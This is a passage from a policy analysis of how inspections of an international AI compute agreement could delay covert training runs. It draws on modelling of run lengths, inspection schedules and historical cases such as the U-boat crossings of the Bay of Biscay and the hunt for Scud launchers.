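The longest worthwhile training run, in years, is one divided by the sum of the growth rates of computing power per dollar, software efficiency and spending. A developer that planned a longer run would do better to start later. Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. At current rates, computing power per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, software efficiency threefold and spending 3.5-fold. The logarithms add up to 2.67, so the longest worthwhile run is 0.375 years, or 4.5 months. For a restrictive agreement like the MIRI team's draft, Parshall uses growth of 6%, 50% and 3% a year, taken from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. The logarithms then add up to 0.49 and the longest worthwhile run is about two years,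 so Parshall sets inspectors the target of finding a covert run within two years.

The same reasoning shows how much delay a tax really causes. Take a job that needs 12 months of an evader's chips with today's methods, and let the evader postpone the start whenever that would let it finish sooner. A 50% tax then delays it as follows:

| What improves | Longest worthwhile run | Delay from a 50% tax |
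|---|---|---|
| Software only, 1.5-fold a year | 30 months | 12 months |
| All three, restrictive agreement | 24 months | 12 months |
| Software only, threefold a year | 11 months | 7.6 months |
| All three, current rates | 4.5 months | 3.1 months |

In the top two rows, a 24-month run is not too long, so the evader starts at once and inspections delay it by the full 12 months. If software improves threefold a year, the evader does better to wait 8.6 months and then train for 10.9, finishing after 19.5 months instead of 24. Without inspections, it would have finished after about 12.

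The last row probably understates the delay that inspections cause. A covert project can't easily raise its spending 3.5-fold a year or keep buying the newest chips, so it benefits mainly from better software, and how much the software improves depends on the agreement. If the agreement slows research everywhere, or at least keeps the results from the evader, the same slowdown from inspections causes several times as much delay as it would if other developers were still racing.

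Larger taxes can push a run well past the worthwhile limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that, with internet connections of 100 megabits per second, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much on scattered small sites as in one place. An evader that couldn't buy the extra hardware would need six years for a run that would take two years in one place. If software improved 1.5-fold a year, the evader would finish soonest by waiting about 2.2 years to start, and would still need 4.7 years in total, including the wait.

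Progress can also make a late result less valuable to the evader. Parshall points out that completed covert compute loses value at the same rates, about 39% a year under the restrictive agreement and 93% a year at the current pace. At the current pace, an evader that finished a year late would have a model that others could reproduce with a fourteenth of the effort. Faster progress therefore shortens the delay, but each month of delay takes more value from the result.

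### A covert project with a four-hundredth of the world's chips

*AI 2040: Plan A* contains the most detailed attempt to model a covert project. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published this scenario in July 2026. It recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). In the scenario, this delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

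In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 1/400 of the world's roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of the world's total goes to AI research and development, so the project's compute equals about 1/200 of that half. The scenario's team said in a reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading AI companies had before the deal.

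An evader could plausibly hide half a million chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. But those chips only had to get past American export controls, while an evader under an agreement would also have to hide its chips from inspectors inside the country for years.

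Precautions that halved such a project's compute again would not stop it from breaking the MIRI team's draft agreement. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for run times, 500,000 H100s reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 34 minutes, or 67 minutes with a 50% tax. The delay would matter for a much larger run. Reaching 10^28 FLOP takes about eight months without the tax and 15 with it.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects is mainly about how many chips an evader could divert. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could get 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States clear evidence. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives the median as roughly 0.5%. Inspections that imposed a 50% tax would slow a project with 1.4% of the world's compute, which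 is close to the worst case, to about the speed of an untaxed project with 0.7%, which is close to the median.

They probably would not manage it. Most of the losses near 50% came from hiding from power meters at declared sites or from keeping small clusters within a memory cap. A state with undeclared chips might ignore the cap and lose only about 5%, which could reduce 1.4% to 1.33%. The uncertainty about the number of diverted chips is far larger than that difference.

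Even a real halving of a covert project's speed may be unnecessary if the project is already slow enough. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports the team's calculation for a country that hides 1.5% of its compute and trains a dangerous military AI. It would take "somewhere north of a decade" before that AI could improve itself fast enough to give the country a decisive advantage. The plan is meant to be finished by about then, so doubling this breakout time to 20 years would add nothing if the estimate is right.

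The tax is more useful as insurance against the estimate being wrong. The team puts the chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%. The co-author gives around 20% for a slightly different event, that a project overtakes the deal or is on course to. These are judgments about a fictional future, but they are high enough that a tax could do some good.

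According to the AI Futures Project, a covert project must both stay undetected and progress fast enough, and it has less than a 10% chance of doing both. Detection reduces the chance of the first, and the tax reduces the chance of the second. Suppose the project has a 40% chance of staying undetected and, if it does, a 25% chance of being fast enough, which gives 10% overall. A tax that reduces the 25% to 12.5% would lower the overall chance to 5%, as would better inspections that reduce the 40% to 20%.

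The AI Futures Project concludes that a covert project wouldn't be worth attempting at such odds. A reader objects that China might want the deal simply because it slows America down, and might run a covert project whatever its chances. If the reader is right, inspections wouldn't deter the covert project, but they would still slow it.

The project can also learn from other developers. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates the share of all AI progress that would leak to covert projects in a usable form. It is 38% if companies have to publish their training code and methods, 24% if only a select group of auditors and researchers sees them, and 7% under the strictest secrecy. In the scenario, companies have to publish so that outsiders can check the safety of their work, and a lack of chips is meant to keep the covert project slow. With 38% of progress leaking, software progress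 would offset a tax sooner than under strict secrecy.

A halving probably matters most if the agreement stops AI development altogether. One of the scenario's authors argues that a covert project with 100,000 chips gains little geopolitical advantage while the permitted frontier keeps moving, but might gain a lot if everyone else has stopped. By 2040, it might have made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The slowdown could keep the project behind permanently if the frontier keeps moving, but can only delay it from getting ahead if everyone else has stopped.

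The chips may not last that long, though. Another participant in the discussion thinks most of them break after about five years of use and doubts that a covert project could replace them. If so, six years of work would already be risky, even starting with new chips. Inspections that halved the project's speed would extend the work to 12 years, and the evader would have to replace its chips partway through.

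### When hiding makes capture more likely

The extra months delay the evader and also give inspectors, informants and foreign intelligence services more time to find the run. This longer exposure can cancel out the benefit of hiding.

Suppose an evader that takes no precautions has a 50% chance of finishing a 12-month run uncaught. If the risk of being caught is the same every month, it is about 5.6% per month, since 0.944^12 ≈ 0.5. If the evader takes precautions that double the length of the run but don't reduce that monthly risk, it has to go 24 months without being caught, and its chance of finishing falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

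To do better than 50%, the precautions have to cut the monthly risk by more than half. In general, if a run takes s times as long, hiding lowers the total chance of capture only if

monthly risk with hiding < monthly risk without hiding / s

This holds closely as long as the monthly risks are small. For a run that hiding stretches from 12 months to 24, the results are:

| Monthly risk, compared with no hiding | Chance of finishing uncaught |
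|---|---|
| the same | 25% |
| three-quarters | 35% |
| half | 50% |
| a quarter | 71% |
| a tenth | 87% |

Even at 50%, the evader is worse off, because it has the same chance of success as before and finishes a year later.

An evader can easily meet the condition when the tax is small. Pausing for six visits a year takes up about 7% of the time, so it only has to reduce the monthly risk by about 7% to be worthwhile, and an evader that hides from every visit should achieve far more than that. The condition is hard to meet when the tax is 50% or more. A disguise that triples the length of a run has to remove two-thirds of the monthly risk before it helps. An evader that can't find such a disguise should probably train at full speed and hope to finish early, but inspectors could recognize that run more easily.

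Longer exposure will seldom make hiding backfire on an evader that has calculated the tradeoff, but it does make hiding less effective. For example, a disguise that cuts the monthly risk to a tenth but doubles the length of the run leaves about a quarter of the original total risk.

An evader with a deadline might buy more chips instead of taking longer, but it would then have more sites to hide, which increases its exposure in much the same way. The memory cap raises the number of 16-chip sites that Parshall's evader needs for 10^26 FLOP from 124 to 298. This reduces the number of random visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one site from 2,796 a year to 1,172. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the number of visits needed falls from 284 a year to 10.

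#### Where the exposure argument is weaker

The calculation assumes that every month brings a new and equal risk of discovery. That seems reasonable for some risks: in any month, an engineer might defect, a machine might need an outside technician, or inspectors choosing sites at random might pick the right one. Other risks come mostly at the beginning. If a detector hasn't recognized a disguised run after a week, it may never do so. Some of the disguised runs that Kimpson and colleagues simulated would never have raised an alarm, so that detector would have missed them even if they had lasted twice as long. Repeated visits to the same well-hidden room may likewise keep missing it. Longer exposure helps inspectors only if they keep trying new places or new methods.

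The evader also need not spend all the extra months training. An evader that benefits from threefold yearly software growth and faces a 50% tax would wait 8.6 months and then train for 10.9, about as long as it would have trained without the tax. At a declared site, the chips can do permitted work during the wait, and there is no run for inspectors to find. At an undeclared site, the hidden chips are a violation even while idle, so the evader would have to delay acquiring them to avoid exposure during the wait. Fast software progress can therefore remove most of the extra exposure and part of the delay.

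### The objection from law and economics

Economists who study law enforcement, such as Malik, usually count efforts to avoid detection as a waste. Sanchirico's 2006 article *Detection Avoidance* adds that punishing those efforts is partly self-defeating, since it gives offenders a reason to hide them too. On this view, an inspectorate that makes evaders hide better creates a problem for itself.

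The objection is partly right here. Precautions lower the chance of getting caught, since a sensible evader wouldn't take them otherwise, and what an evader learns from hiding one run will help it hide the next. Inspectors may respond with more visits and better equipment, which would also burden compliant operators.

But in Malik's model the offender spends money on avoidance, which doesn't slow the offense. A company that spends $1 million on disguising a leak pollutes the river just as quickly. An evader that hides an AI run often uses compute it needs for the run, so the run takes longer to complete and inspectors have longer to discover it. The other parties lose some chance of catching the evader, but they gain time before the run is complete.

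Whether this is a good exchange for them depends on how far ahead they look. Take the evader from the table that cuts its monthly risk to a quarter by doubling the length of its run:

| | Without hiding | With hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Evader's chance of success | 50% | 71% |
| Date of the model, if it succeeds | month 12 | month 24 |

Until month 24, the other parties are better off if the evader hides, because it can't have the model yet. After that, they face a 71% chance that it has the model, instead of 50%. Suppose they want to minimize the expected time the evader has the model in the first H months. Without hiding, this is 0.5 × (H − 12), and with hiding it is 0.71 × (H − 24). The two are equal at H ≈ 53 months. The other parties should therefore prefer that the evader hide if they need only four years, perhaps to finish their own safety research or to build better verification, but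 not if they need the agreement to hold for ten.

The better the evader hides, the sooner the break-even point comes. If precautions cut the monthly risk to only 40% of what it was, the evader has a 57% chance of success, and the other parties are better off for almost nine years. If precautions cut the risk to a tenth, the evader's chance rises to 87%, and the other parties' advantage ends after about 40 months. Both cases are better for the other parties than having no inspections, since the evader would then be certain to have its model in month 12.

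## Historical searches that may have slowed their targets without catching them

All the losses described so far come from experiments or calculations, but older searches involved real evaders. People have argued that four of these searches slowed their targets even when they caught little: Allied air patrols against German submarines, the 1991 hunt for Iraqi missile launchers, the UN inspections of Iraq's weapons programs, and the policing of drug smuggling.

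### Telling a slowdown from a failed search

A defender of inspections can count any result as a success, either because inspectors found a covert run or because the evader must be losing months to hiding it. An inspectorate with little to show for its budget would be tempted to make this argument, since it could excuse any failure that way.

Aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers for six weeks during the 1991 Gulf War, but UN inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed a single one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. The article also reports that the Pentagon's spokesman told analysts a "body count" was not the only measure, and that what mattered was whether the hunt had interrupted or slowed the launches. That may be right, but the Pentagon had an incentive to propose another measure when it lacked evidence of destroyed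 launchers.

The claim can still be tested, because a target that lost time to hiding should leave different evidence from one that the search did not slow.

| Evidence | If hiding slowed the target | If the search had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Output | lower than it would have been without the search | unchanged |
| Timing | delays grow when the target takes new precautions | delays follow some other cause |
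| Concealment | uses people, equipment or time that the work needed | cheap, or paid for with spare resources |
| The target's own records | blame the search for delays | show normal progress, or blame something else |

None of these signs is enough alone. Output may drop because the target has run out of supplies, and a target can spend heavily on decoys without working any slower. The evidence is convincing when the target's records show the size of the delay and other causes can explain only part of it. If the records show that work continued at its normal pace, the search failed.

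### U-boats in the Bay of Biscay

German submarines (U-boats) sailed from ports in occupied France and had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach Allied shipping in the Atlantic. British aircraft began to patrol the bay in September 1941. A U-boat ran on batteries underwater and had to surface to recharge them with its diesel engines. It averaged about three knots submerged and fifteen on the surface, according to a U.S. Department of Defense history, so submerging to avoid aircraft slowed it considerably.

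*U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (McCue, 1990) reconstructs the campaign from Allied records and the war diary of Karl Dönitz, the German submarine commander. A boat that stayed on the surface could cross the bay in 30 hours. Spending less time on the surface was safer but slower. A boat that surfaced for 21 hours needed 42 hours in all, and one that surfaced for 14 hours needed 71. Cutting surface time from 14 hours to 13 added another 54 hours, for a total of 125.

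The diary also shows roughly how long real crossings took. It gives the number of crossings each month and the average number of boats in the bay, from which

average crossing time = boats in the bay × days in the month / crossings

In January 1942 there were 3.94 boats in the bay on average and 50 crossings, so a crossing took 3.94 × 31 / 50 = 2.44 days, or about 59 hours. The same calculation for longer periods gives:

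| Period | Crossings | Submarines sunk in the bay | Average crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 1942 | 324 | 0 | 63 hours |
| July–December 1942 | 469 | 4 | 67 hours |
| January–June 1943 | 603 | 14 | 69 hours |
| July–August 1943 | 120 | 18 | 98 hours |
| September–December 1943 | 237 | 5 | 113 hours |

In 1942 the patrols sank only four boats in 793 crossings. The boats were already taking about twice as long to cross as they would have on the surface, because by December 1941 they had learned to surface only at night. It's hard to say how much of that delay the patrols caused, because the figures don't cover the period before the patrols began.

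The change in 1943 is much clearer. In April, Dönitz ordered the boats to surface by day and fight back with antiaircraft guns. From May to July, the aircraft sank 24 submarines, one of them Italian. Dönitz then told the boats to stay submerged as much as possible. By the last four months of the year, a crossing took 1.65 times as long as in the first six, and the aircraft were sinking little more than one boat a month. Someone who counted only sinkings that autumn would have concluded that the patrols had stopped working.

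German sources support this reading. Llewellyn-Jones's *Elusive victory* describes a naval command increasingly worried about the delays in the bay and, from late 1942, urgently looking for ways to reduce them, including the snorkel, an air pipe that let a submerged boat run its diesel engines. So the Biscay case has good evidence from both the timing and the target's own records.

The delay added about 45 hours each way, or almost four days per cruise. McCue estimated that a boat that did not refuel stayed at sea for about 40 days, so it lost around 9% of its cruise.

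McCue also modeled the campaign mathematically from January 1942 to January 1944, with and without the patrols. With the patrols, the U-boats sink 1,703 merchant ships. Without them, the U-boats sink 26 more ships if they keep submerging as before, because no patrol aircraft are destroying U-boats, and 145 more if they cross on the surface. In this model, the patrols saved 145 ships, 119 of them (82%) by making the U-boats submerge.

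Sinking U-boats saved few ships because the French ports could not repair U-boats fast enough. Those that got home often waited months, so losing some of them did little to reduce the number hunting in the Atlantic.

The split is approximate. For most of the second half of 1943 the model assumes crossings of 125 hours, while the diary implies an average of about 108. The total effect is also modest, since 145 ships are less than 8% of the 1,848 sunk in the model when there are no patrols and U-boats cross on the surface. Removing the submarine tankers that refueled U-boats at sea has a larger effect, lowering the model's total by 484 ships. The tankers were partly a way to avoid the patrols, because each refueling saved a boat two trips across the bay. In 1943 the Allies used decoded German messages to find and sink the tankers. A historian who saw only that U-boats were sinking fewer ships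 could easily credit the air patrols with a decline caused by codebreaking.

The U-boats may even have hidden too much. In another version of the model, in which the aircraft keep flying, boats that always cross on the surface sink 1,822 merchant ships, while boats that always submerge as much as possible sink 1,568. More of the surfaced boats are lost, but the rest have more time to hunt. The caution wasn't necessarily a mistake, because Dönitz had good reasons to care about losing crews as well as sinking ships. But in the model, submerging reduces the boats' sinkings by more than the aircraft would have if the boats had stayed on the surface.

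Some precautions were useless. The Germans wrongly suspected that Allied aircraft could detect U-boats by infrared light, and the British planted false evidence to encourage that suspicion. The Germans used paint meant to hide the boats from infrared, but it made them easier to find by radar.

### The hunt for Scud launchers

When a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, mostly at night, from launchers mounted on trucks. The Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993), an official study for the US Air Force, counts about 1,460 strikes on missile-related targets. About 215 of these were reported as attacks on mobile launchers, while most of the others hit fixed launch sites, possible hiding places and factories.

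Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, but the survey could not confirm any of these kills. Most of the objects they hit now seem to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other things that looked like launchers on a sensor. GulfLINK's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, a Pentagon paper, says that all of them may have been. Crews saw 42 launches from the air but could locate the target well enough to attack it in only eight cases, according to the extract from the survey's summary in Frontline's *ss-1 scud*. A launcher could be five miles away ten minutes after firing, so an aircraft that arrived then had to search about 78 square miles (π × 5²).

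Yet Iraq's missile launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days of the war to about one a day in the remaining 33. A declassified Air Force document on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive of Gulf War records, attributes the drop to the intensity of the hunt.

That conclusion depends on what Iraq would have done without the hunt. The Air Power Survey compares the war with 1988, when Iraq fired missiles at Iranian cities without facing a concerted air attack. Over the whole 1991 war Iraq averaged 14.7 launches a week, about 35% below the 1988 rate, which implies a 1988 rate of about 14.7 / 0.65 ≈ 22.6 a week. If the hunt caused the entire difference, it acted as a 35% evasion tax.

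Iraq launched 33 missiles in the first week of the Gulf War, almost 50% more than in an average week of 1988. *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts* (Kipphut, 2003) reports that by the third day, aircraft were hunting over the suspected launch areas around the clock. The other 55 launches were spread over about five weeks, at roughly half the 1988 rate. Iraq might have fired the missiles it had ready and then slowed down even without aircraft overhead. Kipphut adds that launches picked up again in the last week of the war, while the hunt continued. This suggests that Iraqi commanders had a good deal of control over the rate and may have been saving missiles for later.

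The launch crews' methods of hiding don't settle whether the searches slowed them, either. The crews avoided giving off radio signals before a launch, put out decoys, and drastically cut their set-up time. UN observers could not tell the best decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards. Decoys take labor and money but don't delay a launch, and a shorter set-up makes launching quicker. Other precautions probably did slow the crews. According to the survey, orders probably traveled only by landline or courier, which might help explain why coordinated salvos became rarer.

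The survey had no access to Iraqi records, so we can't tell whether crews abandoned launches because of aircraft or because they had no orders to fire. I would be surprised if constant air patrols had no effect, but the launch figures are consistent with anything from a small effect to a large one.

Better records survive from an earlier missile hunt, Operation Crossbow, in which Allied aircraft attacked the German V-1 and V-2 programs from 1943. The American bombing survey after the war concluded that the attacks had delayed the weapons by three to six months. According to the Air Power Survey, those earlier investigators could read captured enemy documents. The delay was real, but most of it came from damage to launch sites, factories and supply lines rather than from the effort of hiding.

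Once the Germans started firing, they switched to small, simple launch sites under heavy camouflage. Kipphut puts their average at just over 80 launches a day during the summer of 1944. German sources maintain that air attack never directly prevented a launch. If they are right, the search for launch sites achieved little, because the Germans had found a way to hide that barely reduced their output.

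### Iraq's weapons programs under inspection

After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. UN inspectors worked there until December 1998 and again from November 2002 until shortly before the March 2003 invasion. Of the four cases, this is the hardest to interpret, but it is also the closest to a covert AI run, because the inspectors were looking for long projects that the state could hide inside ordinary buildings.

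When the bombing of Iraq began, the coalition's target list included only one nuclear complex besides a uranium mine. The list had eight nuclear targets by the end of the war, and UN inspectors had uncovered 21 nuclear facilities by the end of October 1991. The Air Power Survey concludes that the bombing had no more than "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for atomic weapons.

The most thorough later evidence comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion and reported in 2004. According to its key findings, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group*, Saddam Hussein first tried to hide the entire nuclear program, but aggressive inspections forced him to admit it existed and to destroy or surrender parts of it. The inspections were therefore very valuable for detection.

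Hiding its nuclear program also set Iraq back. Just after the 1991 Gulf War, it destroyed some of its own nuclear facilities to conceal how large the program had been. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the work on centrifuges for enriching uranium, buried key documents and components in a garden. Inspectors did not find them, but Iraq got no use from them in the twelve years before he handed them to American investigators in 2003.

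It is much harder to say how far such precautions slowed the program as a whole. The Survey Group found that Iraq's ability to rebuild its nuclear program steadily decayed after 1991, but several things could have caused this:

- Inspectors removed or destroyed equipment.
- Sanctions cut Iraq's income and its access to foreign parts.
- Wartime bombing had put almost 88% of the country's generating capacity out of action, and enriching uranium takes a lot of electricity.
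- Saddam may have decided to wait. The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the war, quotes the Survey Group's finding that he wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons later.

A leader who postpones a program to get sanctions lifted leaves much the same record as one who is struggling to keep a program hidden. According to a CIA article on the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam made different choices about weapons of mass destruction at different times. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, find that fear of detection and of the response had some deterrent effect in Iraq, though it was far from complete.

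Between the end of 1998 and late 2002, Iraq had no UN inspectors to hide from, but sanctions continued. If hiding from inspectors had been the main thing holding the nuclear program back, the program should have recovered in those four years, but the Survey Group describes continued decay. By then, lost equipment, sanctions and Saddam's own choices probably mattered more than the daily burden of concealment. This is only a rough test, because Iraq might have expected the inspectors to return, and it doesn't cover the early 1990s, when the hiding was most intense.

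Iraq is therefore good evidence that inspections can find a hidden program and some evidence that hiding one takes a lot of resources. It provides no usable estimate of the delay, even though investigators could question the people involved and read captured files.

### Drug smuggling

Economists have applied a similar idea to illegal drugs for decades. In *Risks and Prices*, Reuter and Kleiman (1986) treat enforcement as a cost of doing business. Smugglers and dealers charge more because they lose shipments, risk prison and pay for precautions, so searches can raise the price even of drugs they miss.

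Their analysis also explains why border searches may have little effect on a drug's street price: dealers add most of that price after the drug enters the country. Suppose, with invented figures, that a kilogram costs $20,000 just inside the border and sells for a total of $100,000 on the street. If better searches raise the smuggler's costs by $4,000, the border price rises by 20%. If the later dealers still add $80,000, the street price rises by only 4%. If each dealer instead added a fixed percentage, the street price would also rise by 20%.

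Drug prices can be used to test whether searches slow their targets without access to anyone's secret records, and the results are discouraging. Cocaine became much cheaper in the United States during the 1980s while enforcement grew. The price might have fallen further without that enforcement. But in *Does Tougher Enforcement Make Drugs More Expensive?*, a review of the research, Pollack and Reuter (2014) found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices further. They do conclude that prohibition itself keeps drugs far more expensive than they would be in a legal market. That effect includes everything that makes an illegal business inefficient, so searches can account for only part of it.

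Smugglers also adapted by bringing more of their cocaine through Mexico when the United States concentrated its anti-smuggling effort on South Florida in the 1980s. A new route may cost money to set up, but if it works as well as the old one, the smuggler has that expense only once, and the searchers have to start again. The equivalent for a covert training run would be a disguise that takes months to develop but then uses almost no compute.

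### Where the likeness to computing breaks down

Of the four cases, only Biscay has a measured delay that clearly resulted from hiding. It would be a mistake to apply its numbers to data centers, partly because the patrols were more like a power meter that records continuously than like six inspections a year. Allied aircraft spent 8,700 hours over the bay in July 1943. Averaged over the month's 744 hours, that is almost 12 aircraft on patrol at any moment, day or night, so a U-boat had to hide for the whole crossing.

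Delays in the historical cases also prevented some harm permanently. A U-boat that spent four extra days underwater lost four days of hunting, and the merchant ships that passed in the meantime were safe. Fewer Scud launches likewise meant fewer missiles falling on cities that week. A covert training run produces nothing harmful until it is finished or nearly finished, so delaying it gives the other parties more time but doesn't permanently spare them a share of the harm.

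Traveling submerged was also slow for physical reasons that a captain couldn't change. The Germans needed more than two years from the start of the patrols to get snorkels into service, and McCue estimates that a snorkel would have cut the crossing to about 75 hours with no time fully on the surface. An AI evader might remove a similar penalty with new software, installed on every chip within days. It might also need equipment such as batteries, which would take longer. Nobody knows how quickly evaders would improve, but the U-boat war is probably a poor guide.

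U-boat crews were afraid of being killed, at times with good reason, while engineers on a covert training run may have much less to fear. In the Bay of Biscay, crossings became much longer only after aircraft had sunk 24 submarines in three months, so an inspectorate that has never caught anyone may find it harder to make evaders take precautions.

The claim would be easier to test for AI training in one respect, because training runs leave detailed records. Every checkpoint has a timestamp, and logs show when the chips were working and on what. If a covert run came to light years later, investigators could add up the pauses and compare their dates with those of visits and rumors. They could also compare the finishing date with the evader's original plan, which nobody could do for the Scud crews. However, an evader might delete the logs, and investigators would see only the runs that came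 to light, which might not be typical. Their operators might have hidden carelessly and lost little time, or hiding might have slowed the runs so much that somebody eventually talked.

Governments could test the effect of inspections without waiting for a defector. They could give two teams the same chips and the same training job, tell both to keep it hidden, and send inspectors at random to only one of them. The difference in finishing dates would directly measure how much the visits delayed the work. Repeating the trial with different amounts of notice would replace several of the guesses in the stand-down example, such as how long it takes to clear a site and how often a team stops for a false warning. The evasion teams in Melman's 1958 study only had to devise plans, whereas these teams would have to carry them out. Volunteers who risk only losing an exercise will probably stop for fewer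 rumors than people who fear prison, so a trial might underestimate the time lost to false warnings. But if both teams finished at the same time, people who claim that inspections slow covert training would have to explain why.

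## Choosing an inspection schedule and limiting the burden on compliant sites

An inspectorate can plan its visits to catch an evader, to slow it down, or both. More visits usually serve both aims, because they bring more chances of a catch and more interruptions. But inspectors have a limited number of working days, and how they divide those days can favor one aim over the other.

### Many short visits or a few long ones

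Suppose inspectors can spend 12 days a year at one declared data center. They could make twelve one-day visits, each with a 10% chance of finding a covert run, or two six-day visits, each with a 50% chance. If the visits are independent, the chance of at least one find over the year is:

- twelve short visits: 1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%
- two long visits: 1 − 0.5^2 = 75%

An inspectorate that cared only about catching evaders would choose the long visits by a small margin.

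Short visits delay the evader much more. In the stand-down example, a one-day visit stopped training for four days, because the evader also had to clear the site, wait and restart. Those three extra days are the same for a visit of any length, so a six-day visit stops training for nine days. Twelve one-day visits a year therefore stop training for 48 days, while two six-day visits stop it for 18. A 12-month run takes 13.8 months with the short visits and 12.6 with the long ones. If visits continue at the same rate, the chance of catching the run before it finishes is about 77% either way, so the three-point gap in detection closes over a whole run.

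This comparison is too kind to both schedules, though. The detection figures assume that inspectors find the run in its normal state, while the delays assume that the evader stops it before they arrive. If stopping works, there is less to find:

| Effect of the pause on each visit's chance of a find | Twelve one-day visits | Two six-day visits |
|---|---|---|
| none (10% and 50%) | 72% | 75% |
| removes four-fifths of it (2% and 10%) | 22% | 19% |
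| removes most of it on short visits, less on long ones (1% and 30%) | 11% | 51% |
| Days the evader loses | 48 | 18 |

If a pause cuts the chance of detection by four-fifths on every visit, short visits do slightly better on detection as well as delay. But inspectors who stay for one day may see little beyond what is running that day, while those who stay for six can read logs, compare them with electricity records and interview staff. This seems more realistic, and would produce something like the 11% and 51% in the table. Wasil and colleagues think data center visits will probably need chips with activity logs to catch unauthorized training, and going through logs takes time.

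In that case, short visits gain 30 days of delay but lower the chance of detection by 40 percentage points. This trade is worthwhile only if the other parties care about no more than the first 15 months or so after the run starts, judging as before by the expected time that the evader has its model.

Travel time is another disadvantage of short visits. If each visit requires two extra days of travel and preparation, two long visits take 16 days of an inspector's time. Five short visits take 15 days, and the evader loses 20 days, but the chance of catching the evader is only 41% even if pausing hides nothing. Inspectors who live near the site avoid this problem, but they may be hard to recruit because of the pay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000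 to $3 million. The same researchers report that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. Twelve visits a year to every data center would be about five times that rate.

### Whether to give notice

If the evader gets no usable notice and takes no other precautions, it loses no training time, and inspectors keep their full 72% or 75% chance of catching it. If it gets notice of twelve short visits, it loses 48 days, but inspectors might have only an 11% chance. Anyone looking more than about 15 months ahead should prefer visits without notice, so warning evaders on purpose to slow them down would be a mistake.

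Surprise inspections are hard to arrange. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework for auditing AI companies that reserves short-notice inspections for its highest level of assurance, which the framework's designers consider not yet feasible.

New START had a compromise that might suit data centers. Myers (2010), who headed the agency that would escort Russian inspectors, explained it to the US Senate in *Implementation of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection and Escort Provisions*. Russia had to announce a visit at least 32 hours before its team landed in Washington or San Francisco, but didn't have to say which base it would visit. The agency then alerted every base served by that airport. The Russians named the base within four hours of landing, and their escorts had 24 hours to get them there.

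Seventeen American facilities were open to inspection, and Russia could make 18 visits a year. If the facilities and visits were split evenly between the two airports, each facility would get about nine alerts a year but only one visit. An evader at a data center under similar rules might stop its covert training run for every alert. Suppose it loses two days to each of the eight false alerts, with a day and a half spent waiting for inspectors to name a site and half a day spent restarting. If it also loses four days to the real visit, it loses 20 days a year, rather than the four it would lose to the visit alone. A compliant site has nothing to clear away, so an alert requires little more than keeping some staff on call.

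The evader in the example needs only about a day to clear up, so it could ignore every general alert and act only if inspectors named its site, 24 hours before arriving. To prevent this, inspectors would have to name the site just a few hours before they arrived.

General alerts could also help inspectors catch the evader. A compliant data center has no reason to change what it is doing when inspectors land in the country. If one site's power draw or network traffic repeatedly changes after alerts, inspectors can go there next. The evader could hide the change by running similar permitted work while the covert training is paused, but that takes preparation, and the substitute work may not look the same on a meter.

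### What ticket inspectors show about being visible

Bus companies face a related choice between uniformed and plainclothes ticket inspectors. Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026), in *Visible or Covert?*, compared the two at PostAuto, the largest regional bus operator in Switzerland. They grouped 178,686 inspection records from 2025 by bus line, month, time of day and type of inspection, which gave them 19,882 observations of plainclothes inspections and 1,466 of uniformed ones.

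Plainclothes inspectors caught 0.61 fare dodgers an hour and uniformed inspectors caught 0.41. But PostAuto doesn't assign uniforms at random, and uniformed inspectors more often work on lines through larger towns, where more people have season tickets. To adjust for such differences, Wallimann and colleagues used 71 characteristics of the lines in a causal forest, a machine-learning method that compares inspections made in similar circumstances. After the adjustment, wearing a uniform reduced catches by 0.156 an hour, about 26% of the average. The estimate could still be off if uniformed inspectors differ in ways the data don't record, such as experience.

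Uniformed inspectors caught fewer people even though both groups checked about the same number of passengers an hour. A likelier explanation than slower work is that some passengers buy a ticket when they see the uniform. Others may get off the bus or avoid the inspector, which would also reduce catches.

A method for choosing between plainclothes and uniformed inspections on each line recommended plainclothes in 91.8% of cases. But it maximized catches, so it counted a passenger who paid because of a uniformed inspector as a loss. The study also didn't measure whether people who see uniformed inspectors are more likely to pay on later trips. A company that mainly wants to collect fares might therefore choose more uniformed inspections.

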